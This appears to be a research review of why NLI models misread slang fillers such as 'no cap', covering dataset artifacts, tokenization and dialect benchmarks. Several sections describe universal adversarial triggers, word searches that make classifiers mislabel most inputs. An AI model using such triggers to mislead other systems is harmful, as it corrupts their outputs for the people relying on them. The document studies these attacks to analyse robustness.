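Rare words can get high PMI scores by accident, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. Without this adjustment, a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, would get the maximum score. With it, the word's counts for the three labels become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI for contradiction is only about 0.02. A word that never occurs has a count of 100 for every label and a PMI of about zero. If "deadass" and "tbh" are absent from the training data, as Aluguvelly reports,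 this kind of artifact can't directly explain errors on them. It could explain errors on "no cap", because the model has seen "no" many times.

Negation words are strong clues to contradiction, but they aren't common. None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, or 7.6% of MultiNLI's. The link between negation and contradiction also depends on who writes the hypotheses. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most strongly linked to contradiction were all negations in the part that non-experts wrote, but only one of the top three was a negation in the part that experts wrote.

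A clue in the data affects a model only if the model learns to use it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing the test pairs into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. A standard NLI model that read both sentences scored 92.4% on the first group and 69.4% on the second. Some pairs in the second group may simply be harder, but the gap suggests that the model relied partly on the same clues as the classifier.

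Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their program puts the word "the" at the front of every hypothesis, then estimates which replacement would most raise the probability of a chosen wrong label across a batch of pairs. It swaps that word in and repeats the process. For entailment pairs, the search found "nobody", and adding it made one model label 99.43% of those pairs "contradiction". The words the search found largely matched those with high PMI.

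Wallace and colleagues also tested high-PMI words directly, without the search. Putting "no" in front of each hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on entailments to 2.26%, while "tv" lowered it to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. The result for "no" overstates the problem, because "no boys play football" does contradict a premise about boys playing football. But adding "no" doesn't make most hypotheses false as clearly as this, and "tv" doesn't negate anything.

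Triggers had much less effect on true contradictions, lowering accuracy by 8 to 19 points on average. Two explanations could both be true. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models answer "entailment" only when the premise and hypothesis match closely, and one fixed word can't create a match with every premise. Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictions usually contain other giveaway words, which keep the model answering "contradiction" when a misleading word is added.

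Later work supports the link between clues and triggers. In tests that included SNLI, *MINIMAL* (2021) found that the words most informative about a label can also serve as triggers. Triggers don't have to be gibberish, either. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for natural-sounding phrases that mislead a film-review classifier, and cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%. But their phrases, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", express an opinion that conflicts with the review, so they change the text's meaning much more than "no cap" does.

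### Could "no cap" explain the lean by itself?

Each filler ends about one hypothesis in nine. Suppose the other eight fillers act like Verma and Agarwal's random words, which turned 7% of entailments into contradictions. For the average to reach 14%, "no cap" would need a rate of

$$9 \times 14 - 8 \times 7 = 70\%$$

The same calculation for neutral pairs gives about 73%. Verma and Agarwal's triggers turned 74% of neutral pairs into contradictions, so 73% is possible. But those triggers turned only 41% of entailments into contradictions, even though a program had selected them to cause errors. "No cap" would have to cause many more errors than the average trigger, even though it isn't at the front of the sentence, where "no" looks most like a negation.

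If two fillers were responsible, each would need a rate of only about 40%. "Deadass" is a reasonable candidate for the second, given Aluguvelly's example. This arithmetic uses rates from a different copy of the model, so it shows only that one or two harmful fillers could produce much of the lean toward "contradiction".

Two results count against the artifact explanation. In the stress tests, the "not" in "and false is not true" did not increase false contradictions. Aspillaga and colleagues removed the premises from MultiNLI and found that RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT scored between 35.2% and 35.5% on the matched set, no better than always choosing the most common label. They conclude that these models don't rely on clues in the hypothesis.

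That conclusion may be too strong. The models had learned from complete pairs, so a missing premise is a very unusual input. A model that gives the same answer whenever the premise is missing would score about 35%, even if "no" influences it when a premise is present. Keeping the premise and adding "no cap" would be a more informative test.

### What the tokenizer may expose

ELECTRA's tokenizer probably splits several of the fillers into pieces. It first takes the longest opening of a word that is in its vocabulary, and the vocabulary almost certainly includes the common word "dead". Unless it also contains "deadass" or a longer opening such as "deada", the first piece of "deadass" will be `dead`. By the same reasoning, the first piece would be `low` for "lowkey" and `high` for "highkey". The splits in the table are likely but unconfirmed.

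| Filler | Likely pieces in ELECTRA | What the pieces suggest in a photo caption |
|---|---|---|
| deadass | `dead` + `##ass` | Someone is dead |
| lowkey | `low` + `##key` | Something is low |
| highkey | `high` + `##key` | Something is high |
| frfr | `fr` + `##fr` | Nothing obvious |
| tbh | `tb` + `##h` | Nothing obvious |
| no cap | `no`, `cap` | There is no cap |
| on god | `on`, `god` | Something to do with a god |
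| real talk | `real`, `talk` | People are talking |
| bet | `bet` | Someone is gambling |

These splits give 17 pieces for the 12 words in the nine fillers, an average of about 1.4 pieces per word. RoBERTa's published token counts imply an average of very roughly 1.5. RoBERTa uses a different tokenizer and could split the words in different places, but the similar averages make it likely that RoBERTa also splits about half of the fillers' words.

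Splitting a filler into pieces obviously explains a push toward contradiction only for "deadass". Gururangan and colleagues note that "sleeping" is linked to the contradiction label because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. "Dead" would conflict with activities too, although they don't list it. "Low" and "high" are descriptive words, which, like "tall", tend to go with the neutral label.

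Even when the tokenizer splits "deadass" into `dead` and `##ass`, a model trained on enough examples of the word could learn that this pair has nothing to do with death, because the encoder adjusts each piece's vector according to its neighbours. Much more slang in RoBERTa's pretraining text would therefore reduce this kind of error, and so would a larger network that makes better use of few examples. Aluguvelly's comparison changes both the pretraining text and the network size, so it can't separate their effects.

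Splitting also can't explain errors on "no cap", "on god", "real talk" or "bet", because these consist of ordinary whole words. The model may instead take the words in their usual sense and read "no cap" as a claim about hats. Aluguvelly similarly suggests that the model treats a filler as content, but attributes this to the word being unfamiliar.

The issue goes beyond slang. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) describes NLI as a task in which labels shouldn't depend on differences such as British or American spelling, though tokenizers may treat less common forms differently. For filler words, however, the tokenizer explains at most part of the problem.

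### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing results make it very likely that an unmatched word causes much of the accuracy loss, but they provide much less evidence about what causes the extra contradictions. The literal meanings of "no" and "dead" are a plausible but untested explanation. A few small changes to Aluguvelly's experiment would help test it.

Ending the hypotheses with "honestly" would show whether slang matters. Ending them with a nonsense word would test unfamiliarity without slang, as long as none of its pieces contain a real word such as "dead". Moving the filler to the premise would test whether it matters which sentence contains it. In every test, the number of false contradictions matters as much as the accuracy, because a model can get the same number of pairs wrong by answering "neutral".

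The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Experiment | Unfamiliar word read as content | Misleading word pieces | "No" as a clue to contradiction | Any unmatched word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results for each filler | "Deadass", "tbh" and "frfr" do more harm than "bet" | "Deadass" does the most harm | "No cap" does the most harm | All nine do similar harm |
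| "Seriously" or "honestly" as the ending | Less harm than slang | Little harm | Little harm | As much harm as slang |
| A nonsense word as the ending | As much harm as slang | Little harm if the pieces are meaningless | Little harm | As much harm as slang |
| Filler on the premise only | Less harm, since premises can contain extra facts | "Deadass" still does harm | Little harm, since the clue belongs to the hypothesis | Little harm |
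| Filler on both sentences | Less harm, since the words match | Less harm, since the pieces match | "No cap" still does harm | Little harm |

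## What do other robustness benchmarks show about informal and non-standard English?

Rewriting NLI pairs in African American English (AAE) lowers accuracy much less than adding fillers does. A small version of RoBERTa lost 0.8 points when a program rewrote MultiNLI pairs in AAE. When Aluguvelly added fillers to MultiNLI hypotheses, RoBERTa-large lost 3 points and ELECTRA-small lost 6.

The 0.8-point result comes from *VALUE* (2022), in which Ziems, Chen and colleagues rewrote GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Its successor, Multi-VALUE (2023), has 189 rules for imitating English dialects. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* combines those rules with a separate test of typos. Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite, which includes colloquial wording among many other changes.

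| Benchmark | What changes | Task | Closest printed example to a filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALUE | Grammar and vocabulary | GLUE, including NLI | "-ass" in "random-ass bar" |
| GLUE rewritten with Multi-VALUE | Dialect features | Four GLUE tasks | The extra "me" in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?" |
| GLUE with typos | Spelling | Four GLUE tasks | None |
| TokSuite | Spelling, grammar, style and formatting | Multiple-choice questions | "turns out to be" instead of "is" |

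None of these studies reports a separate result for fillers such as "no cap". Naik and colleagues added phrases to the ends of hypotheses, but the phrases were standard English. NL-Augmenter's average loss covers filler words together with many other edits.

### Rewriting sentences in African American English

Ziems and colleagues turned linguists' descriptions of AAE into rules that a program can apply. One rule drops "are" from "We are better than before". Another changes "He doesn't have a camera" to "He don't have no camera". A third adds "-ass" to adjectives that come in degrees, so it can produce "a cold-ass day" but not "this finished-ass project".

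They also needed a dictionary of AAE words and spellings, which they built from tweets. They first trained a program to give each word a vector based on the words around it. Then they took ten known pairs, such as "the" and "tha", and averaged the differences between their vectors:

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{y}_i)$$

Here $S$ is the set of known pairs, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the vectors of the two words in pair $i$. A new pair of words scored highly if the difference between its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as $\mathbf{c}$. They removed mismatched pairs by hand, which left 1,988, including "friend" and "homie", a substitution that Aluguvelly also uses.

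The next table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), averaged over three training runs. MNLI is GLUE's name for MultiNLI. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE is a small entailment dataset. For the last column, AAE speakers either approved the program's version of a sentence or wrote their own.

| Task | Training text | Standard English | AAE grammar only | AAE grammar and vocabulary | Approved or written by speakers |
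|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Standard only | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| MNLI | Both varieties | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| QNLI | Standard only | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| QNLI | Both varieties | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| RTE | Standard only | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| RTE | Both varieties | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 67.6 |

On MNLI, the grammar rules account for 0.6 points of the loss, and swapping vocabulary adds only 0.2. This is close to Aluguvelly's results for slang substitution on the same dataset, where RoBERTa-large lost 0.5 points and ELECTRA-small lost 0.7.

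VALUE also supports the view that replacing words does much less harm than adding a filler. In Aluguvelly's figures, slang substitution might look harmless only because it left most pairs unchanged. In VALUE, however, vocabulary swaps changed the main sentence in 69% of MNLI examples. Even if the other rules changed no further pairs, the average loss per changed pair would be only about $0.8 / 0.69 \approx 1.2$ points.

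The last column is harder to compare with the others. Speakers approved or rewrote only 4,419 MNLI pairs, fewer than half of the total, and those pairs may have been harder or easier than the rest. Comparing the two models on the same speaker-approved pairs is safer. Training on both varieties raised accuracy on those pairs by 1.2 points on MNLI and 0.8 on QNLI, and it did not lower accuracy on standard English.

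RTE doesn't fit the pattern, because the model trained on standard English did better on the AAE version. Ziems and colleagues suggest this is due to chance, since RTE has only about 2,500 training examples. Training on both varieties also raised RTE accuracy on standard English by 2.2 points, so the model may have benefited from seeing a second copy of each example rather than from learning AAE.

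### Which changes produce false contradictions?

Ziems and colleagues also applied their rules one at a time to MNLI hypotheses, leaving the premises alone. For each rule $T$, they calculated

$$r_T = \frac{\text{answers that went from right to wrong}}{\text{right answers to pairs that the rule could change}}$$

This ratio ignores answers that went from wrong to right, so it can't be compared directly with the losses above, but it helps show which wrong label the model chose. All figures in the table except the number of pairs are percentages, and the last three columns combine the paper's six error types.

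| Change to the hypothesis | Pairs | New errors | Wrongly "neutral" | Wrongly "contradiction" | Wrongly "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary swapped | 4,902 | 5.92 | 2.85 | 2.23 | 0.84 |
| Verb endings changed | 1,526 | 2.88 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Auxiliary verb dropped | 1,477 | 4.20 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| Second negative added | 625 | 6.88 | 1.92 | 4.64 | 0.32 |
| "Been" or "done" used | 457 | 3.06 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 0.44 |
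| "Who" or "that" dropped | 324 | 5.86 | 3.09 | 1.54 | 1.24 |

A seventh rule changed only 11 of these pairs and caused one error. The paper gives no figure for the "-ass" rule, although that rule changed the main sentence in 30% of MNLI examples and would have been the closest comparison for "deadass".

The rule most relevant to "no cap" adds a second negative, changing "You don't need any soap" to "You don't need no soap", which means the same in AAE. About 29 of the 43 new errors were false contradictions, a rate twice that of any other rule in the table. This fits the idea that models associate "no" with contradiction even when it doesn't change what the sentence claims.

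The high rate may have another cause. These hypotheses already contained a negation before the rule changed them, so the model may have been close to predicting "contradiction" anyway, and any small change could have altered its prediction. Dropping an auxiliary verb adds no negative word, yet more than half of the errors it caused were also false contradictions.

Results for the "been" and "done" rule suggest that the effect of an added word depends on which word it is and where it goes. This is some evidence against the explanation that any word missing from the premise would do as much damage as slang. The rule can add a word, as when "Detroit Pistons played better last year" becomes "Detroit Pistons done played better last year", but it made only 3% of the right answers wrong. Verma and Agarwal's random words, by contrast, lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy on entailments by 19 points.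 The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and "done" sometimes replaces "has" or "had" instead of adding a word.

When the program swapped vocabulary, the most common error was to label an entailment "neutral". Ziems and colleagues suggest that reduced overlap between the premise and the hypothesis causes this error. With Verma and Agarwal's random words, more entailments were also mislabeled "neutral" than "contradiction".

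### Changing only the tokenizer

If models misread slang mainly because their tokenizers split it into pieces, a tokenizer that learned its vocabulary from tweets should help. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens pretrained a BERT model with each of several tokenizers. The models had the same design, with about 110 million parameters, and the same pretraining text, which ranged from Reddit posts and fan fiction to scientific articles.

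They then fine-tuned the models on four GLUE tasks: MNLI, QNLI, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and recognising duplicate questions. They tested each model on the original sentences, on a copy with typos, and on a copy in which Multi-VALUE had rewritten each example in one of five dialects, chosen at random. The dialects included urban AAE, Indian English and Appalachian English.

The figures are average accuracies over the four tasks. The last two rows come from an additional experiment with different pretraining text.

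| Tokenizer | Original | Typos | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall (32,000 entries) | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| Learned from Wikipedia | 80.7 | 68.3 | 79.3 |
| Learned from Twitter | 81.1 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| 500 entries | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 128,000 entries | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 |
| Wikipedia, with books and web pages for pretraining | 82.1 | 68.9 | 79.6 |
| Twitter, with books and web pages for pretraining | 82.4 | 70.4 | 80.5 |

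With the best tokenizer, dialect rewriting lowered accuracy by 2 points and typos lowered it by 13. The typos were very dense, though. For example, "Where can I find ethical hackers?" became "Wher're cacn I fien ethical hackprs?" The comparison therefore doesn't show that one typo is worse than one dialect feature. Multi-VALUE, the dialect rewriting tool, also failed on 3% to 18% of the examples, depending on the task, and left those unchanged.

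Typos lowered the model's score by 7 points when its vocabulary had only 500 entries, compared with 14 points when it had 128,000. A tokenizer with few entries already splits most words into short pieces, so a swapped letter changes less of what the encoder receives. This advantage is specific to spelling, so it would not help with "no cap", which is spelled correctly.

Learning the tokenizer's vocabulary from Twitter instead of Wikipedia made no significant difference to the average over the three versions, even though the Twitter tokenizer kept "lmao" whole and the Wikipedia one split it into `l`, `ma` and `o`. This result counts against missing vocabulary as a general explanation for errors on non-standard English.

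Benchmarks that test typos or dialect grammar are weaker evidence about fillers, because having a token for "lmao" would rarely help a model with either. A tokenizer that kept "deadass" whole might help on sentences that contain "deadass" and make no difference elsewhere.

The additional experiment also complicates the result. With more edited pretraining text, from books and web pages, the Twitter tokenizer averaged 77.8 over the three versions and the Wikipedia tokenizer 76.8. This text is closer to what ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa were trained on. The Twitter tokenizer's lead was largest on typos, at 1.5 points, and was 0.9 points on the dialects. Each tokenizer had only one pretraining run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

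### Colloquial wording in TokSuite

Altıntaş and colleagues made a similar comparison with existing tokenizers. They trained 14 language models with about a billion parameters each, every one with a different tokenizer. The models had the same design, mixture of training text and, wherever their vocabularies overlapped, starting weights.

Their main English test has 40 easy questions in the form of unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is". The model chooses the most probable of four endings. Native speakers then wrote altered versions of the questions. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

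$$\text{drop} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

A model that gets 95% of the original questions right and 80% of the altered ones has a drop of about 0.16. This table gives the results for English register and style.

| Change | Average drop | Lowest and highest of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened like a web search | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Abbreviations | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
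| Emoji in place of words | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.36 |
| Colloquial wording | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Changed word order | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Substituted characters | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

These models had no NLI fine-tuning, so the drop for colloquial wording can't come from clues in SNLI or MultiNLI. It may partly reflect their English training text, which came from FineWeb-Edu. Of the corpora Deas and colleagues compared, FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of AAE documents, and it probably contains little other informal writing.

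Altıntaş and colleagues discuss only one English example of colloquial wording, "Turkey's capital turns out to be", which three models got wrong. The phrase suggests that the answer is surprising but, like a filler, doesn't change which city is the capital. Its words are ordinary English, so a model can apparently misread a casual comment on a fact even when it contains no unfamiliar slang.

Tokenization doesn't seem to be the main reason for the colloquial drop. The ByT5 tokenizer reads bytes and has no entries for words, so it can't favour formal words over slang, yet its drop of 0.15 was almost exactly the average. In a separate spelling test, changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week misled six models, although both words had their own tokens. The word "cap" in "no cap" could mislead models in a similar way.

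Vocabulary coverage is a better explanation for some of Aluguvelly's emoji losses than for the losses from fillers. The Aya tokenizer has a single token for the Japanese flag, and the Aya model had the smallest emoji drop, at 0.11. The XGLM and mBERT tokenizers replace the flag with an unknown token, and those models had drops of 0.33 and 0.29.

The individual drops are uncertain because TokSuite has only 1,180 English examples spread over 42 kinds of change. That is about 28 per kind, so a drop of 0.16 may represent only four or five questions. Altıntaş and colleagues also chose original questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which are likely to change after any rewording.

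The paper tests the effect of size by comparing models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained with the same tokenizer. The average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, and the paper concludes that size matters little for robustness. But these averages leave out the register and style tests, so they don't show whether larger models cope better with colloquial wording.

The average also obscures an improvement on English spelling and grammar mistakes, where the drop fell from 0.14 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the largest. Unusual Unicode lettering, such as circled characters, kept the average high by causing drops of about 0.6 at every model size, but it has little to do with how people write "no cap".

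### What can rule-generated text show about real users?

A rule produces two versions of a sentence that differ in a known way, so if a model answers only one correctly, the change must have caused the difference. Real messages don't come with a standard English copy, so a wrong answer could be due to slang, spelling, an unusual topic or something else.

This reasoning also requires the correct label to stay the same, but rules sometimes change it. VALUE's dictionary lists "def" as a replacement for "probably". "Def" normally means "definitely", so the swap turns a cautious claim into a firm one. The program also changed "right church" to "rite church", which suggests a religious ceremony, and inserted a negative into "snow peas", producing "i don't really care fa snow no peas".

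Ziems and colleagues had AAE speakers in Atlanta check their text, whereas Aluguvelly reports no human check. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. For each grammar rule checked, a majority approved at least 91% of the changes. All three approved between 58% and 85%, depending on the rule.

However, the check covered only the grammar changes, not the vocabulary swaps. Ziems and colleagues also left out the "-ass" rule because the speakers found those phrases sensitive, since outsiders often mistake them for obscenity. The researchers asked whether "the words and the order of the words make sense", not whether the NLI label was still correct.

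One of the speakers explained that someone might say "done cut her off" instead of "had cut her off" if they were getting angry as they told the story. Ziems and colleagues treat the two versions as true in the same situations but different in social meaning. Labels don't capture this difference. "Deadass" and "no cap" have a similar effect when they convey only that the speaker is serious.

VALUE also applies as many AAE rules as it can, without judging whether they suit the context, whereas real speakers vary their use of AAE with the situation. Some of the speakers who reviewed the sentences marked them as wrong because they weren't used to seeing AAE in newspaper prose, even where the grammar may have been fine. The results are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a model than for predicting its error rate for AAE speakers.

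Using a neural network to rewrite the text doesn't necessarily solve this. Ziems and colleagues tried one that produced more varied and sometimes more natural sentences, such as "you look weird as hell Boris". But it also invented details and left out names, which could change the correct label. Asking speakers to write their own versions avoids much of this but is slow. Speakers wrote 930 of the 4,419 speaker-approved MNLI examples.

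Real users' choices about when to add fillers could also change how often each label is correct. Aluguvelly's program adds "no cap" whether or not the hypothesis is true. If people mostly use the phrase for boasts and exaggerations, as Merriam-Webster's description suggests, real claims that end in "no cap" might be false more often than SNLI captions are. A model that leans towards "contradiction" would then make fewer mistakes on real messages than on the test pairs, but it would still reject true claims because of their phrasing.

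## Do larger and newer language models still misread slang?

Several language models from 2024 lost accuracy on fillers or on questions written in African American English (AAE). The published tests don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 handle fillers. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest general-purpose model that Aluguvelly tested, lost 1.6 points on SNLI when a filler ended the hypothesis. Aluguvelly prompted it for a one-word answer and gave it no worked examples, and acknowledges that adding examples or letting the model reason first could change the result in either direction.

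The preprint can't show how size affects general-purpose models either. It describes ELECTRA-small as 25 times smaller than GPT-4o-mini but gives no parameter count for GPT-4o-mini. The figure instead matches the size ratio between RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-small.

### Knowing a slang word and leaving it out of an inference

A model is more likely to label "Boys play football no cap" correctly if it interprets "no cap" as "no lie", but it also has to leave the phrase out when it compares the hypothesis with the premise. It could define "no cap" correctly and still label the pair a "contradiction", because defining a phrase and judging entailment are different tasks.

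A model could also label the football pair correctly without knowing what "no cap" means, by ignoring any odd words at the end of a sentence. It would then misread "The man has no cap", where "cap" means a hat.

A test of both abilities would ask the model to define each filler, then give it the same NLI pair with and without the filler. The useful figure is how often the filler changes the answer when the model knows the word:

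$$P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{definition correct})$$

If this rate is high for "no cap" but low for "honestly", knowing what the slang means isn't enough for a model to ignore it. If the rate is equally high for both, the problem isn't specific to slang. The test would also need sentences such as "The man has no cap", so that a model couldn't succeed by deleting the phrase everywhere. Most published tests of slang check only whether a model knows what it means.

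### Does RoBERTa resist fillers because it read more informal text?

Aluguvelly suggests that RoBERTa-large loses less accuracy to fillers than ELECTRA-small because its pretraining text included more informal writing. But the two models differ in several other ways that could also explain this.

| | ELECTRA-small | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 million | 355 million |
| Tokenizer | WordPiece, about 30,000 entries | Byte-level BPE, about 50,000 entries |
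| Pretraining task | Find the replaced tokens | Restore the masked tokens |
| SNLI errors, clean text | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| SNLI errors, fillers | 19.8% | 10.2% |
| MultiNLI errors, clean text | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| MultiNLI errors, fillers | 24.5% | 12.4% |

RoBERTa's advantage also depends on whether one measures points lost or the percentage increase in errors. On SNLI, fillers raised ELECTRA's errors by 81% and RoBERTa's by 49%, but on MultiNLI they raised both models' errors by about 32%. RoBERTa lost fewer points on MultiNLI, but it started with about half as many errors.

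A stronger model could lose less accuracy on slang without knowing any more of it. If RoBERTa's greater size widens the gap between the scores of its top two labels, the same shift in scores from "deadass" will change fewer of its answers.

The emoji results also fit the informal-text explanation poorly. Emoji are common in informal writing, yet both models lost about eight points on SNLI when emoji replaced words. This evidence is weak because the two tokenizers handle emoji so differently that similar losses could have different causes.

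A direct test would pretrain the same model twice. Both copies would have the same size, tokenizer, training task and number of training words. One copy's text would include conversational writing such as forum comments and chat messages, and the other would have an equal amount of edited text in its place. After identical fine-tuning on SNLI, the effect of the conversational text would be

$$\Delta = L_{\text{edited only}} - L_{\text{with conversation}}$$

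where $L$ is the accuracy lost when a filler ends the hypothesis. A positive $\Delta$, repeated over several training runs, would support Aluguvelly's suggestion. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would show whether size reduces the loss by itself.

A third copy of the model could be pretrained with the conversational text but without any document that contains one of the nine fillers. If it did as well as the copy trained on all the conversation, the benefit would come from reading casual writing in general. If it did worse, the model would need to have read the fillers themselves. ELECTRA-small is a sensible choice for this test because small models take little compute to pretrain.

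The tokenizer comparisons by Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens and in TokSuite don't show whether larger and newer language models still misread slang, and TokSuite's averages for different model sizes leave out colloquial wording.

### Detecting slang

*Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can detect slang in film subtitles. Three annotators read each sentence, and the resulting dataset has 7,488 sentences with slang and 17,512 without. One task is to decide whether a sentence contains slang, and the other is to pick out the slang words.

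The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the model's detections that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the slang that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Training on labelled slang | Sentence F1 | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Yes | 81.6 | 68.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| XLNet-large | Yes | 64.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3 | No | 81.4 | 54.0 |
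| GPT-3.5 | No | 84.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4 | No | 84.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 90.1 | 77.8 |

GPT-4, without training on the task, did no better than a RoBERTa model trained on it. It did worse at the word level, partly because the GPT models often didn't answer in the required format. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the newest model in the table is a November 2023 preview of GPT-4.

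BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, in the first two rows, offer a fairer comparison for the informal-text question than ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large do. They are similar in size and both learned by restoring masked words, but RoBERTa trained for longer on far more text. It scored only about three points higher on each task. The extra text may have added a little knowledge of slang, although the models' tokenizers also differ and detecting slang isn't the same as ignoring it.

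Slang is harder to detect when a word also has a standard meaning, as "cap" does. *The SlangTrack Dataset* (Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,712 uses of ten such words, collected from tweets and a historical corpus. One is "salty", which can describe soup or a person who resents losing. The best system, a fine-tuned BERT-large with added information about sentiment and emotion, outperformed the large language models in the comparison. Its F1 score was 92% on standard uses but only 72% on slang ones.

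Even perfect detection wouldn't be enough, because a model should ignore slang used as filler but must interpret slang that carries the sentence's claim. If it ignored "salty" in "She was salty after losing", it would lose the meaning of the sentence.

### Choosing and producing slang

*Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested whether seven models could restore Australian and Indian slang that had been removed from sentences. It used 377 phrases, with examples from Urban Dictionary and new scenarios written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models could answer with any word, they gave the exact phrase only 2% of the time on average. Telling the four generative models to use slang from the right country raised their average only to 4%. When those four chose from a list of four phrases, they were right 49% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

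The open-ended score understates how well the models understand slang. In one item, the model must fill in the blank in "i'd rather ride on the ____ as opposed to taking the stairs". A fluent speaker could write "lift", "elevator" or "escalator", but at most one would count as correct. In another case, a model got the meaning but not the phrase, writing "pie" where the original had "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie.

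Multiple choice can have the opposite problem. For "i just got bitten by a ____", the options were "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". Anyone who recognises the last two as descriptive words can rule them out by grammar, even without knowing that a mossie is a mosquito.

The next table gives the percentage of correct choices on the Gemini-written scenarios.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Australian | Indian |
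|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | September 2024 | 39 | 50 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | November 2024 | 39 | 41 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | July 2025 | 59 | 80 |
| Granite 4.0 | 1 billion | October 2025 | 35 | 47 |

Neither size nor release date predicts the models' ranking well, so differences in training probably matter too. Qwen3 was far ahead of OLMo 2, which is larger and older. Granite 4.0, the newest and smallest of the four, had the lowest Australian score. Dilsiz and colleagues ran compressed copies of small models on a laptop, and none was close in size to the leading commercial systems, so their tests can't support their conclusion that slang is a blind spot "even for state-of-the-art systems".

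Producing slang is a different skill from understanding it. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama-3. The models strongly tended to invent new words, while people also gave new meanings to existing ones, as with "cap". GPT-4o's invented words averaged between 2.4 and 2.6 word parts, compared with 2.0 for the human ones. Its definitions were often about cheerful topics such as energy and laughter, while the human definitions often concerned sex and other taboo subjects.

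This suggests that what GPT-4o has learned about typical slang differs from real usage. It doesn't show that GPT-4o misreads slang that people write, since a person can understand "no cap" without being able to invent a convincing new phrase.

### Do models and people interpret Gen Z slang alike?

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models rate sentences, including Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". Each sentence received 40 ratings from 1 to 10, on questions such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning. The study analysed human ratings from 211 undergraduates with an average age of about 19, who are more likely than most adults to know the slang.

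They first compared the ratings directly, then looked at which sentences each group treated as similar. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the list of 40 ratings for sentence $i$, the distance between two sentences is

$$d_{ij} = \lVert \mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_j \rVert$$

A high correlation between the human distances and a model's distances means that people and the model group the sentences in similar ways. The paper calls these groupings representations, but they come from the answers, not the models' internal vectors.

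Across all categories, GPT-4's distances correlated with human distances at about 0.64, the highest or nearly the highest of the four main models, depending on the prompt. The three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 reached only 0.49 with one prompt and 0.19 with another. In both versions of the experiment, models matched people better on plain and emotional sentences than on figurative ones.

The paper also compares three of Google's Gemma models and concludes that size has no effect. For Gen Z slang, however, the correlation was 0.43 for Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters and 0.69 for Gemma-4 with 31 billion. These two models are close in size but from different generations, so the improvement could come from newer training. It could also be chance, because there were only 20 meaningful slang sentences. On emotional sentences, agreement with people fell across the series from 0.70 to 0.31.

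None of the 40 ratings measures whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence. A model could rate "This food is gas" exactly as a student would and still get an NLI pair wrong when the hypothesis ends with "no cap".

### Informal language inside a model

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) directly examined the internal vectors of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents each vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. Researchers can then check which features become active for a given kind of text.

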